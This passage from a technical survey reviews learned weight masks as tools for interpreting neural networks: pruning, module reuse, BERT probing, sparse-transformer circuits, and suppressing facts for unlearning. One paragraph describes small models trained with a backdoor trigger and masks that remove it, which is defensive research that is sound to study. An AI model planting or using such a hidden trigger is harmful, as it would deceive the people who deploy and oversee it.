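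The conditions describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes. On the text used to write them, 13.2% and 12.0% of weights in the two dense models passed. The rates fell to 9.0% and 5.0% on one new sample of text, and to the 1.5% and 0.4% given earlier on a stricter test over ten samples. Most of the apparent success in dense models therefore came from the choice of text.

### Pruning well is not explaining well

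Many of these scores come from research on pruning, where researchers judge a score by how well the smaller network performs. Molchanov and colleagues removed 30% of ResNet-101's parameters, and its accuracy fell by only 0.02 percentage points. But they kept training the network as they pruned it, so the remaining weights could compensate for those removed.

Their results for another image network, VGG11, give a stronger reason for caution. After they removed 76% of its parameters, its error rose from 29.16% to 29.35%. A network of the same size trained from scratch had an error of 30.00%, and an older pruning method reached 31.38%. The network trained from scratch contained none of the original weights, so an error close to 30% is weak evidence that a pruning method kept the weights the original relied on.

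Scores that agree with exact removal can still lead to poor pruning. In a smaller image network, *Optimal Brain Damage* scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual damage from removing filters, but pruning with them worked poorly. Molchanov and colleagues squared the scores to calculate the correlation, but the pruning rule kept their signs. It therefore removed filters with negative curvature estimates first, including some whose removal changed the loss a lot.

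Older pruning comparisons are also of limited use here because pruning only has to find weights that the network can spare, while an explanation has to identify the weights that the network uses to compute its output. A pruned network can reach the same accuracy through a different computation. Citing Gale and colleagues (2019), Arora and colleagues say that masks with a sparsity penalty need a lot of tuning and train unstably. This problem applies less to Matryoshka Attribution, which has no such penalty.

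### When a learned mask is worth its cost

Learning a ranking of whole components can take about as little compute as a first-order score. Arora and colleagues trained theirs with 500 backward passes per task, while their first-order baseline used 100 to 1,000 and integrated gradients with 30 points on the path used 3,000 to 30,000. There is therefore little reason to settle for a first-order score unless each example needs its own ranking.

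For individual weights in a large model, a first-order gradient score needs one running total per weight, while a learned mask also needs optimiser memory for each weight and many more passes. It therefore makes sense to start with the gradient score, remove the selected weights together, and compare the damage with that from removing random weights of the same magnitudes from the same matrices. If the measured damage is far from the sum of the individual scores, interactions between weights matter and a learned mask is worth trying, perhaps over rows instead of single weights.

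A close match doesn't rule out backups, because a group like the four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, which are nearly harmless to remove one at a time, might never reach the list. Single-weight scores therefore aren't enough to show that a model *doesn't* depend on some group of weights, and the extra computation needed to search over joint removals is easier to justify for that purpose. Exact removal is still better for learning which inputs each weight affects, if the network is small or the list of weights is short.

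## What masks that keep a function show about a network's organisation

A keeping mask picks out a small part of a trained network that can perform a function without the rest. Comparing the masks learned for several functions shows whether the network uses the same weights for them. Csordás and colleagues used masks to study whether networks specialise, which means using different weights for different functions. They also studied whether networks reuse weights, which means performing the same function with the same weights wherever it is needed, much as a programmer writes an addition routine once and calls it in two places.

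That study and two others from 2021 and 2023 are now dated, and their networks were tiny by current standards, but the tests they introduced are still useful.

If A and B are the sets of weights that two masks keep, and |A| is the number of weights in A, the overlap measures are

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

IoMin = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of weights that both masks selected, divided by the number that at least one mask selected. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) is the share of the smaller mask's weights that the larger mask also selected. If a mask of 100 weights lies entirely inside a mask of 380, IoMin is 1 but IoU is 0.26.

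Nobody knows how much overlap a well-organised network should have, so Csordás and colleagues relied mainly on accuracy. They applied the mask for one job and tested the network on examples of the other. They also inverted the masks, removing the weights that a mask had kept and restoring the rest, to see whether the network still worked.

### Two operations in one network

The first two networks received a pair of two-digit numbers and an instruction to add or multiply them, and had to output the last two digits of the result. One was a feedforward network with five layers of 2,000 units. The other was an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several time steps. Once each network was almost perfect at the task, Csordás and colleagues froze it and learned one mask for addition and another for multiplication.

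Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the IoU could not have exceeded 0.26 even if multiplication had used all of addition's weights. The masks overlapped more in the first and last layers, where the two operations share inputs and outputs, than in the layers between. The feedforward network's accuracies were as follows:

| Weights kept | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
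| All | 100% | 100% |
| Addition mask | 100% | 0% |
| All except the addition mask | 13% | 69% |
| Multiplication mask | 1% | 100% |
| All except the multiplication mask | 20% | 17% |

Each mask isolates one operation. Multiplication still partly works without addition's weights, but addition mostly fails without multiplication's. In the LSTM, however, both operations scored 6% or below under either inverted mask.

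When the networks had only their addition weights and received a multiplication problem, the feedforward network tended to add the numbers instead, while the LSTM tended to output a number that was neither the sum nor the product. This suggests that the two operations were more entangled in the LSTM.

### The same operation twice

To test whether networks reuse weights for a repeated operation, Csordás and colleagues trained them to take four numbers, a, b, c and d, and output a + b and c + d. Each pair had its own input and output units. A network could have used the same hidden-layer weights for both sums, but the masks for the two sums had few weights in common.

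| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on pair 1 | Accuracy on pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Pair 1's | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Pair 2's | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | Pair 1's | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Pair 2's | 99% | 2% |

Random guessing would be correct 1% of the time. A feedforward network can't use one adder for two sums at once, so the researchers gave it one pair at a time and set the other inputs to zero. The LSTM could have done the sums one after the other, but it used separate sets of weights for them even when the researchers forced it to work in sequence by presenting the pairs separately.

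Some of the damage in the table was inevitable, because removing a pair's weights also cuts the input and output connections that only that pair uses. In a further test, Csordás and colleagues restored all the weights in the first and last layers and removed the selected weights only from the hidden layers. Accuracy was around 90% on both pairs, including the pair whose hidden weights had been removed. The networks apparently contained several subnetworks that could add, and a keeping mask drops the redundant ones.

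If a network has spare adders, two masks might overlap little just because they keep different ones. To check this, the researchers copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, which made the pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers. The two masks then shared almost all their hidden weights. This counts against the spare-adder explanation, since the method can evidently detect reuse when it exists.

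Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are alike. They tentatively suggest that to reuse an adder, a network must bring numbers from different places into the same format. An ordinary network has no separate mechanism for moving data, so the weights that move it also transform it. They also saw little reuse when a network learned to read handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each task. Only the first layer needed to change, yet the tasks shared less than 20% of their weights until the network ran out of free ones. Networks too small for their task tend to share more, so these results mostly describe networks with capacity to spare.

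### Weights for particular combinations

A lack of reuse could help explain why networks often fail on new combinations of familiar parts. SCAN is a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which a network must translate into "JUMP JUMP". Networks that see "jump" only by itself during training usually fail on "jump twice", even if they have seen other verbs with "twice". They may have learned a general rule for "twice" but had too little evidence that it applies to "jump", or they may have learned no such rule and only recognise patterns.

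To separate these explanations, Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on a random sample of all the commands, after which both could handle "jump twice". They then froze the networks and learned masks on restricted data in which "jump" appeared only by itself. If a network had one rule for "twice", the mask should have kept that rule's weights, because commands with other verbs still depended on them. But the masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump". In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the jump action.

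Transformers trained on five kinds of problem from the Mathematics Dataset, including sorting numbers and differentiating polynomials, showed a similar drop in accuracy. Masks learned on easy problems lowered accuracy on hard problems of the same kind, although the same rules govern both. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret because the hard sets can include some easy problems.

Csordás and colleagues take these results as evidence that the networks had not learned general algorithms. The SCAN result supports this better than the mathematics result. A network with a general method might need stronger or more precise signals for hard problems than for easy ones, and a penalised mask trained on easy problems would remove the weights that only the hard ones need. Difficulty is a less likely explanation in SCAN, because the restricted data still combined other verbs with "twice". The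 masked networks still did better on the held-out commands than networks trained only on the restricted data, so some general ability had survived.

The last experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Csordás and colleagues learned one mask on all the classes and ten more, each with a different class left out. They fixed the final layer so that the missing class kept its output connections. In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60%, and in a 110-layer network it fell almost to zero for some classes. Accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the small network often labelled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background.

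These masks probably overstate how much of the network is used for only one class. When the training data contains no airplanes, removing evidence for "airplane" doesn't raise the loss and can even lower it, because the network stops mistaking other things for airplanes. Removing the weights specific to cats improved accuracy on dogs, and vice versa. The experiment shows that a network can lose one class with little harm to the rest, but some of the weights may have been removed because doing so reduced both the penalty and the loss.

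### Finding a function or creating one

Learning a mask is a form of training, so it could create a function that the original network didn't have. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers got random, untrained networks to do simple tasks by masking alone. To check their own masks, they applied them to about half of a network's layers and left the others intact. If masking had changed what a layer computes, the intact layers should have received signals they couldn't use. Accuracy fell only slightly, except when they masked the early layers of the large feedforward network for double addition. Separately trained masks also agreed closely, with an average IoU of 93% for pairs of CIFAR-10 classes.

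Researchers often test what grammatical information a language model contains by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts, for example, each word's part of speech from the frozen model's activations. A powerful classifier might learn the task itself, so high accuracy doesn't prove that the model already contained the information. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) addresses this problem by learning hard concrete masks over the frozen weights of BERT, an early language model, together with a simple output layer. Apart from what the output layer learns, this probe can only remove parts of the model.

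They compared it with an ordinary probe with one hidden layer. As controls, they ran both probes on BERT with its main layers reset to random values, and again with its word representations reset too. A good probe should score high on the trained model and low on the random ones.

| Task and probe | Trained | Layers random | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
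| Parts of speech, ordinary | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Sentence structure, mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Sentence structure, ordinary | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names of people and places, mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names of people and places, ordinary | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The mask did better on the trained model in all three tasks. Cao and colleagues also report that it scored lower on random models, but this is true in only three of the six comparisons, and the difference is large in only one. It is fairer to say that the gap between the trained and random models was always wider for the mask. The random models' high part-of-speech scores are less worrying than they look, since the word alone often determines its part of speech.

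They also compared the probes by complexity, measured as the bits needed to write down what each probe had learned. Even with 72 bits, one for each matrix in the model, the mask did well on parts of speech and sentence structure, while the ordinary probe's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits. This comparison seems to favour the mask, because the 72 bits don't include the output layer, which both probes train. A mask that keeps everything passes BERT's full activations to that layer, whereas the simplest ordinary probes compress them to a few numbers first.

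The masks also showed which layers the model used for each task. Masks for parts of speech kept weights in lower layers than masks for sentence structure, and masks for names kept weights in still higher layers. Earlier researchers had found the same order by using a separate classifier at each layer. In the model with random layers, the masks kept weights evenly across the layers, so the order reflects something BERT had learned. The method is still in use. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applies the same kind of mask and rounds its values to zeros and ones at the end.

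### Looking for the parts of one task

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used masks to test whether a network breaks a single task into parts. They trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images. In one task, three of the images showed a shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network might use one detector for "inside" and another for "touching", or match each image to a stored template of the whole arrangement.

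The researchers froze each network and learned a mask for each possible detector. They tested each mask on two sets of examples, one where the odd image failed only on "inside" and one where it failed only on "touching". If the network has separate detectors, the weights in the "inside" mask should do better on the first set. Removing those weights from the full network should also harm performance more on the first set than on the second.

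Lepori and colleagues ran these tests on two convolutional networks and a small version of BERT, whose tasks involved grammatical agreement. The selected weights did significantly better on their own part in all 16 combinations of network, task and part, but the removal test gave a significant difference in only eight.

In a control experiment, Lepori and colleagues learned masks over random, untrained networks and again found weights that could do one part and not the other. Success with a keeping mask was therefore poor evidence that training had produced a separate detector, which is why the removal test matters. That test did distinguish the trained networks from random ones. In the random version of the small BERT, removing the selected weights often hurt the other part more, the opposite of what separate detectors would produce. However, three of the results for ResNet50, one of the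 convolutional networks, were not significantly different from those for random networks.

This control may have been too weak. For each trained network and part, the researchers tried 24 combinations of mask settings and chose the one that gave the largest difference in the removal test on validation data. They reused those settings for the random networks instead of running a separate search.

For one task, which combined "touching" with the number of shapes, Lepori and colleagues concluded that ResNet50 had a small, separate subnetwork for touching and handled number more diffusely. The removal test supports the conclusion that the subnetwork is separate, but it is doubtful that the subnetwork is small, because in two of the three trained copies of the network, the masks for touching kept on average about 25 and 16 times as many weights as the masks for number.

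Lepori and colleagues tested for specialisation but not reuse, so their positive conclusion doesn't contradict the negative one of Csordás and colleagues. A network can have separate parts for "inside" and "touching" and still learn a new copy of each part whenever the inputs come from somewhere else. Lepori and colleagues also had to choose the parts in advance, so their method could miss a network that divides the task differently. Pretraining made the separation more reliable in the language model but had no clear effect in the image networks.

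### Circuits in networks trained to be sparse

Even an accurate mask may help little if it keeps too many weights for a person to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, say that the circuits found by Cao and colleagues' method in ordinary models are too large to interpret directly. The OpenAI team instead trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

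They then learned masks for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. The masks select nodes, such as neurons and the individual channels that attention heads read and write. The weights between the selected nodes are the circuit's edges.

1. Give each node a number between −1 and 1, and keep the node if its number is positive.
2. Replace the activation of every other node with its average over the training text.
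3. Compute the task's cross-entropy and add a penalty for each node kept.
4. Backpropagate as if the sharp step from removed to kept were a smooth curve, and update the numbers.
5. After training, search for the number of nodes at which the task loss is exactly 0.15, and adjust the scale and offset of the outputs to correct their confidence.

A loss of 0.15 means that the circuit gives the correct token a probability of about 0.86, as a geometric average. Gao and colleagues' method uses no random draws. Good results took a lot of tuning, with 256 mask-training runs for each model and task combination. The learned masks found much smaller circuits than a gradient-based ranking at every target loss. Gao and colleagues also tried hard concrete masks, which did no better.

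On average, circuits in the sparse models had about 16 times fewer edges than circuits in dense models with a similar loss on the training text. Some of this difference is automatic, because a sparse model has fewer edges between the same nodes. In a dense model, 100 nodes that feed another 100 have 10,000 edges between them. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered at random, the same nodes have about ten. The 16-fold reduction makes circuits easier to trace, but it doesn't show that the sparse model needs 16 times fewer nodes.

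The clearest example is a circuit of 12 nodes and nine edges that selects a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. Near the start of the model, one channel becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first channel to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The researchers removed some leftover nodes by hand and spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied this closely.

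Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits were necessary. When they removed only a circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact, the model performed much worse on the task. By this measure the circuits are both sufficient and necessary, although Drori has since challenged how well they describe the original models.

Another circuit led to a prediction about the intact model. The model determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checking whether the result is high enough. If this is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The intact model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than the circuit's low loss, because the researchers fitted the mask only to the original task and then confirmed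 the prediction without any mask.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect to train frontier models this way. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

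### Whether sparsity makes image models easier to understand

In *Sparse but not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether sparsity has similar benefits in a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Zhang removed up to 70% of a trained model's weights, briefly retrained the model to recover its accuracy, and learned masks over its nodes in much the same way as Gao and colleagues. The table compares the average circuits for 100 categories. The third row follows from the second because the pruned model has 30% of its weights left.

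| | Dense model | 70% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of nodes in the circuit | 29.0% | 41.6% |
| Edges, as a share of the dense model's | 32.4% | 12.9% |
| Edges, as a share of those left in the model | 32.4% | about 43% |
| Accuracy of the circuit | 89.1% | 89.6% |

The pruned model's circuits have 2.5 times fewer edges than the unpruned model's, but only because pruning removed edges throughout the model. They contain more nodes and a larger share of their model's edges. Zhang also found no consistent improvement in how selectively individual neurons responded to one category, or in the accuracy of maps showing which pixels affected the model's decision.

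These results don't refute those of Gao and colleagues, who imposed far greater sparsity during training. Zhang pruned an ordinary model after training, which may leave much of its original organisation in place. Zhang's tasks were also much harder to describe, since recognising a category of photograph involves many more features than choosing a quotation mark.

The size of a circuit also depends on what the search can remove. Zhang's masks select nodes and keep every edge between them. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) searched for individual edges in dense vision transformers. In one model, it found circuits for single categories that kept nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. The two studies used different models and measures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but a circuit found in a dense model may be large partly because the search can remove only whole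 nodes.

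## What masks that remove a function show about where it is stored

Researchers train removal masks to find weights that a function needs, often hoping the mask will also show where a network stores a fact or skill. The simplest training objective, which rewards any rise in the loss on the chosen examples, is uninformative because the mask can succeed by removing weights that all of the network's functions need, like the critical weight in Llama-7B.

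Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, found such weights in three other language models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters each. They zeroed the weights with the most extreme first-order scores, −w · ∂L/∂w. Removing at most 0.0002% of the parameters made all three models collapse on tests of coding, school maths and common sense. In the smallest model, zeroing about 1,500 weights brought scores on most of the tests close to zero. They chose the weights by score rather than with a learned mask, but a mask trained only to raise the loss would tend to select the same kind of weight.

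In one example, the damaged Qwen3-4B was asked to split $20 between Greg and his three siblings, and it repeated "Greg" over and over. When the same number of weights was removed based on size alone, or on gradient alone, the model still answered correctly.

The sign of a weight's score poorly predicted the effect of removing it. Removing the weights with large negative scores caused a collapse too, although it should have lowered the loss.

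Some tests can miss this kind of general damage. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the known critical weights in OLMo-7B, which raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. But its accuracy on easy science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, because a model can still pick one of four fixed answers when it can no longer write coherent text. The controls for a targeted removal mask therefore need to include ordinary text.

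### Specifying what has to survive

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, compared masks with and without such a control. They trained small models on number sequences, some of which contained a backdoor trigger, after which the model had to repeat one fixed token. Removing the weights selected by a mask trained only on the backdoored sequences cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.5% to 1.1%, but it also cut accuracy on normal sequences from 97.0% to 61.6%. When they added a penalty for selecting weights needed for normal sequences, the backdoor disappeared and accuracy on normal sequences was 96.8%.

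Bayazit and colleagues applied the same idea to facts in four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Most of their facts came from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and took the form "A cafe is a restaurant". The model had to predict the last word. Each of the seven WordNet target sets contained 11 to 19 related facts on a subject such as buildings or communication.

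They froze the model and trained the mask with the straight-through method of Csordás and colleagues, using a weighted sum of four losses:

1. **Suppress the target facts.** On these sentences, the damaged model's prediction should be close to a uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability.
2. **Maintain other facts.** On thousands of unrelated WordNet facts, its predictions should match the intact model's.
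3. **Maintain general language.** Its predictions should also match on Wikipedia text.
4. **Keep the removed set small.** This term is the average removal probability.

The first three losses are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another and are zero only when the two are identical. The suppression loss is KL(U ‖ p), where U is the uniform distribution and p is the damaged model's prediction.

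The uniform target avoids the problem described earlier with maximising cross-entropy. Suppose a mask makes the model complete "A house is a" with "tree" at a probability of 0.999. Maximising the cross-entropy for "building" would favour this mask. Minimising the KL divergence from uniform would penalise it, because almost all the probability is on one token. With a uniform target, the researchers also don't have to pick a wrong answer for the model to give.

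Bayazit and colleagues also trained masks with one of the losses missing. When they left out the term for other facts, perplexity rose by about 21,000 on the target facts and 1,700 on the control facts, but by only 0.2 on general text. That mask had disabled the model's ability to handle sentences of the form "A … is a …" in general. General text was too weak a control to prevent this, so the comparison with similar facts matters most.

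### How much the masks suppressed

The paper describes the WordNet masks for the smallest model as 98.6% sparse, meaning that the removed subnetwork contains 1.4% of the maskable weights and the damaged model keeps the rest. This model has about 42 million maskable weights, all in the large matrices of the upper half of its layers, so a typical mask removed roughly 600,000 weights to suppress fewer than 20 facts.

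The table shows how much removal changed perplexity, averaged over the seven target sets and three random seeds. Before removal, perplexity was 162.4 on the target facts, 73.2 on other facts and 37.7 on general text.

| Removed from GPT-2 small | Share removed | Target facts | Other facts | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weight mask | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
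| Learned neuron mask | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The learned weight mask damaged the target facts far more than random removal did, and damaged the controls less. The controls were stable partly because Bayazit and colleagues looked for training checkpoints at which the control perplexities had risen by less than set limits. But a random mask of the same size would usually have raised them beyond those limits.

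The rise of 590.9 overstates the suppression, because one of the seven target sets, the one about magnitude, accounts for more than half of the total. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, which an outlier distorts less, the probability of the correct word fell to about a third of its original value. The word's average rank went from about 45th to 366th out of about 50,000 tokens. The model had become worse at these facts, but its predictions were still far from uniform.

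The effect was also weaker when the wording changed. For three of the target sets, Bayazit and colleagues tested 20 phrasings not used in training, and perplexity rose by 492 to 916. They conclude that the suppression generalises, but the intact model's perplexity on these phrasings already averaged 3,231, so the rise was only about 15% to 28%. Removal had at least doubled perplexity on the training phrasings for the same three sets, so much of what the mask removed may have been specific to the wording.

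Three target sets on each of the larger models gave similar results.

| Model | Share removed | Target facts, learned mask | Target facts, random mask | Other facts, learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 3.6% | +256 | +32 | +2.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.8% | +5,780 | +7 | +3.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.7% | +536 | +2 | +3.2 |

These averages cover only six runs per model, and the results vary widely between runs. One run on the medium model did not suppress its facts at all, and one on the large model raised perplexity by nearly 24,000.

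Neuron masks suppressed the target facts more strongly but did more harm to other facts than removing random neurons. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that each neuron contributes to several functions, so no set of neurons cleanly separates the target facts from the rest. Masking individual weights allows finer control but also gives the mask far more ways to fit 11 to 19 sentences, which could help explain why the weight masks were less consistent between runs.

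The researchers restricted the masks to the upper half of the layers because masks covering every layer suppressed the facts less and did more damage to the control facts. The results therefore can't show whether the lower layers also store the facts. Within the upper half, the weight masks were densest in the first and last of these layers, particularly in a few attention heads.

### Whether fine-tuning brings the facts back

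If removal erases a fact, further training on something else shouldn't restore it. Bayazit and colleagues tested this with CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with five options each. They matched 363 test questions to facts in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and learned masks that suppressed those facts in GPT-2 small. They then fine-tuned the intact and damaged models on the training questions in three ways. The table gives the intact model's accuracy on the 363 questions after fine-tuning, followed by each damaged model's difference from it in percentage points.

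| What fine-tuning could change | Intact | Random weights removed | Neuron mask | Weight mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a new output layer | 37.2% | −3.2 | −6.6 | −14.4 |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 48.7% | −1.8 | +1.3 | −4.0 |
| All the weights | 42.8% | +2.4 | +1.5 | −3.6 |

When only a new output layer was trained, the model with the weight mask scored 22.8%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. The facts were no longer available in a form that the new layer could use. When training could also adjust the model's internal calculations, most of the deficit disappeared. The training and test questions were different, so the model probably recovered largely by regaining access to information it still contained, though some training questions may have covered the same facts. With the neuron masks, which had seemed more destructive, this training removed the whole deficit.

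To check whether the damage was specific, the researchers split the 363 questions in half and learned a mask for each half. Across the three kinds of fine-tuning, accuracy was on average 3.6 points lower on a mask's own half than on the other half. That supports some specificity, but the gap is small, and in one of the six comparisons accuracy was lower on the other half.

### Different masks for the same facts

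If particular weights store a fact, masks trained from different random seeds should select those weights. In GPT-2 small, only about 3.7% of the weights selected by any of three seeds' masks were selected by all three. That is far more than the roughly 0.005% expected for three random masks of the same size, partly because the learned masks concentrate in the same layers and heads. But masks trained from the same seed for three different sets of facts overlapped almost as much, at 3.6%. By this measure, knowing which facts a mask suppressed does little to help predict which weights it contains.

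The shared weights don't seem to be an essential core either. Bayazit and colleagues report that removing only the weights common to all three seeds raised target perplexity by 7.9, compared with 379 for a typical whole mask. Removing every weight in any of the three masks raised it by 1,984 and also did noticeable harm to other facts. (The paper prints the same figures for combining masks across fact sets, so one of the two tables is probably a copying error, and these numbers deserve some caution.)

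The earlier network, whose output is a × b, shows how this can happen. Removing either weight breaks it, so a removal mask with a size penalty selects one of them arbitrarily. A removal mask has this problem whenever weights depend on each other. For example, if a fact passes through a long chain of calculations, the mask can break the chain in many places. A keeping mask has the same problem when weights can substitute for each other.

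Bayazit and colleagues also tried the search in reverse order, first learning a mask that kept only the weights needed to express the target facts, then removing those weights from the full model. Perplexity rose by 154 on the target facts but also by 84 on the control facts. A subnetwork that can express a set of facts on its own evidently includes weights that the model also uses for other facts.

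### Restoring earlier values instead of zeroing

For a behaviour that a model acquired during a known stage of training, zero isn't the only sensible replacement. If θ_old and θ_new are the weights before and after that stage, a mask m can combine them:

θ = θ_old + m ⊙ (θ_new − θ_old)

A mask entry of 1 keeps a weight's fine-tuned value and an entry of 0 restores its pretrained value, so "removing" a weight here means undoing its change. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) calls this grafting, because it transplants a small region of the fine-tuned model onto the pretrained one. The paper looks for a tiny region that recovers the fine-tuned model's performance. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) learns the region by minimising the task loss with an L1 penalty on the mask.

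Restoring weights to their pretrained values, rather than zeroing them, avoids much of the trouble with weights that everything depends on. Suppose a critical weight was 5.0 after pretraining and fine-tuning changed it to 5.1. Zeroing it destroys the model, whatever behaviour the researchers are studying. Restoring it to 5.0 removes only the 0.1 that fine-tuning added, and restoring every weight gives the pretrained model, which works. In the refusal experiment described earlier, Arora and colleagues applied Matryoshka Attribution to the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights, and traced a behaviour acquired in fine-tuning to 1–2% of the parameters.

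The method can find only what changed. If fine-tuning teaches a model to use knowledge it already had, the weight changes contain the new trigger for that knowledge, but the weights that store it may not have changed. A behaviour learned gradually throughout pretraining also has no obvious earlier state to restore.

Restoring only some of the weights can also damage the network. Suppose a network's output is a × b, and fine-tuning changes the weights from 1 and 1 to 2 and 0.5. The output is 1 both before and after, so fine-tuning taught the network nothing. Restoring only a lowers the output to 0.5, and a mask could therefore mark the change to a as important.

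### Suppressing a fact without finding where it is stored

Removing a weight can stop a model from giving an answer even if the answer isn't stored in that weight. Suppose the correct word scores 3 and a rival word would score 4, but an inhibitory weight lowers the rival's score to 1. The correct word then has a probability of 0.88. Removing the inhibitory weight returns the rival's score to 4 and lowers the correct word's probability to 0.27, even though the weights that produce the correct word's score are intact.

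The terms that protect other facts rule out some of these cases. If hundreds of facts share a mechanism for getting an answer to the output, removing the mechanism breaks them all, and the penalty for that pushes the mask toward removing other parameters instead. But the penalty can't rule out a mechanism that serves only the target facts, or only their particular wording.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the layers that look up a fact from the components that later extract it for the output. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, it finds the lookup layers by training small classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations. Methods that trace effects on the output can instead pick out the extraction components, and editing those may leave the fact retrievable by another route. The masks in GPT-2 covered only the upper layers and were dense in attention heads,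 which move information between positions, so they may well have disrupted extraction more than lookup.

Another sign of suppression is that the masked model behaves unlike one that never learned the material. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, applied the balanced mask of Sakarvadia and colleagues to a seven-billion-parameter model that had memorised passages of its training text. Exact recitation of passages from the same source as the mask's targets fell from 99.9% to 6.0%. But when given the start of a memorised passage, the masked model mostly produced nonsense, whereas a model that had not been trained on the passage would have continued it plausibly.

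The same masked model still recited 60.0% of a separate set of memorised historical quotations, so the mask evidently did not remove a general store of memorised text, if the model has one. Merullo and colleagues reduced this to 16.1%, at a similar perplexity, by removing directions in the weight matrices along which the average loss hardly curves. Their edit was less selective in other ways, since the model kept only 66% to 74% of its original arithmetic scores.

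Checking a mask against the true location of a function requires a model in which that location is known. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built such models by controlling which weights each training text could change. They divided the personal details of invented people into six groups and let each group's text change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. They then tried to remove half of the groups with three existing unlearning methods and compared the weights each method changed with the weights that held the information.

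Precision here is the chance that a weight from the right set has a higher change score than a weight from outside it, so random guessing would score 0.5. For email addresses in the one-billion-parameter model, the best existing method scored 0.515 and a method given the right weights scored 0.915, even though the first suppressed the addresses almost as well as the second.

Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on other people's details and asked them for each supposedly forgotten address up to 200 times. All the methods leaked some addresses, and the informed one leaked the least. But for phone numbers and driving licences, the best ordinary method resisted leaks just as well as the informed one. Targeting the right weights may make forgetting more durable, but a method can sometimes make it about as durable without doing so.

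None of the three methods was a learned removal mask, so the experiment doesn't measure how accurately the masks in GPT-2 found their facts. It does show that a method can strongly suppress facts while revealing almost nothing about where they are stored. Training a removal mask on these models would directly test how accurately such masks locate facts. It would be an easy test, because the researchers had confined each group of facts to 5% of the weights, and ordinary training might spread the same facts much more widely.

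## When a learned mask misdescribes the original network

Learning a mask is a form of training, so the masked network may perform a task in a way that the original network never did. This objection is strongest for keeping masks, which delete nearly all the parameters they don't keep.

Deleting weights can create a function. Suppose an input x passes through five parallel connections with random weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.3, −0.7 and 0.6, and the network adds up the results. Keeping only the first two connections multiplies x by 0.5, and keeping only the second, third and fourth multiplies it by −0.8. Five weights have only 32 subsets, but 20 have about a million, which is enough to closely approximate almost any moderate multiplier.

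### Masks on untrained networks

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) froze networks' random weights and learned a probability of keeping each one, using random draws much like those described earlier. An untrained network classifies handwritten digits with about 10% accuracy, which is chance, and a random mask doesn't help. A learned mask raised accuracy to 95.3%. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, a network with six convolutional layers reached 65.3% with a learned mask.

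The researchers then replaced each random weight with a constant of the same sign and scaled up the kept weights to compensate for the removed ones. The learned masks now reached 98.0% on digits and 76.5% on photographs, compared with 97.7% and 78.3% for the same networks with trained weights.

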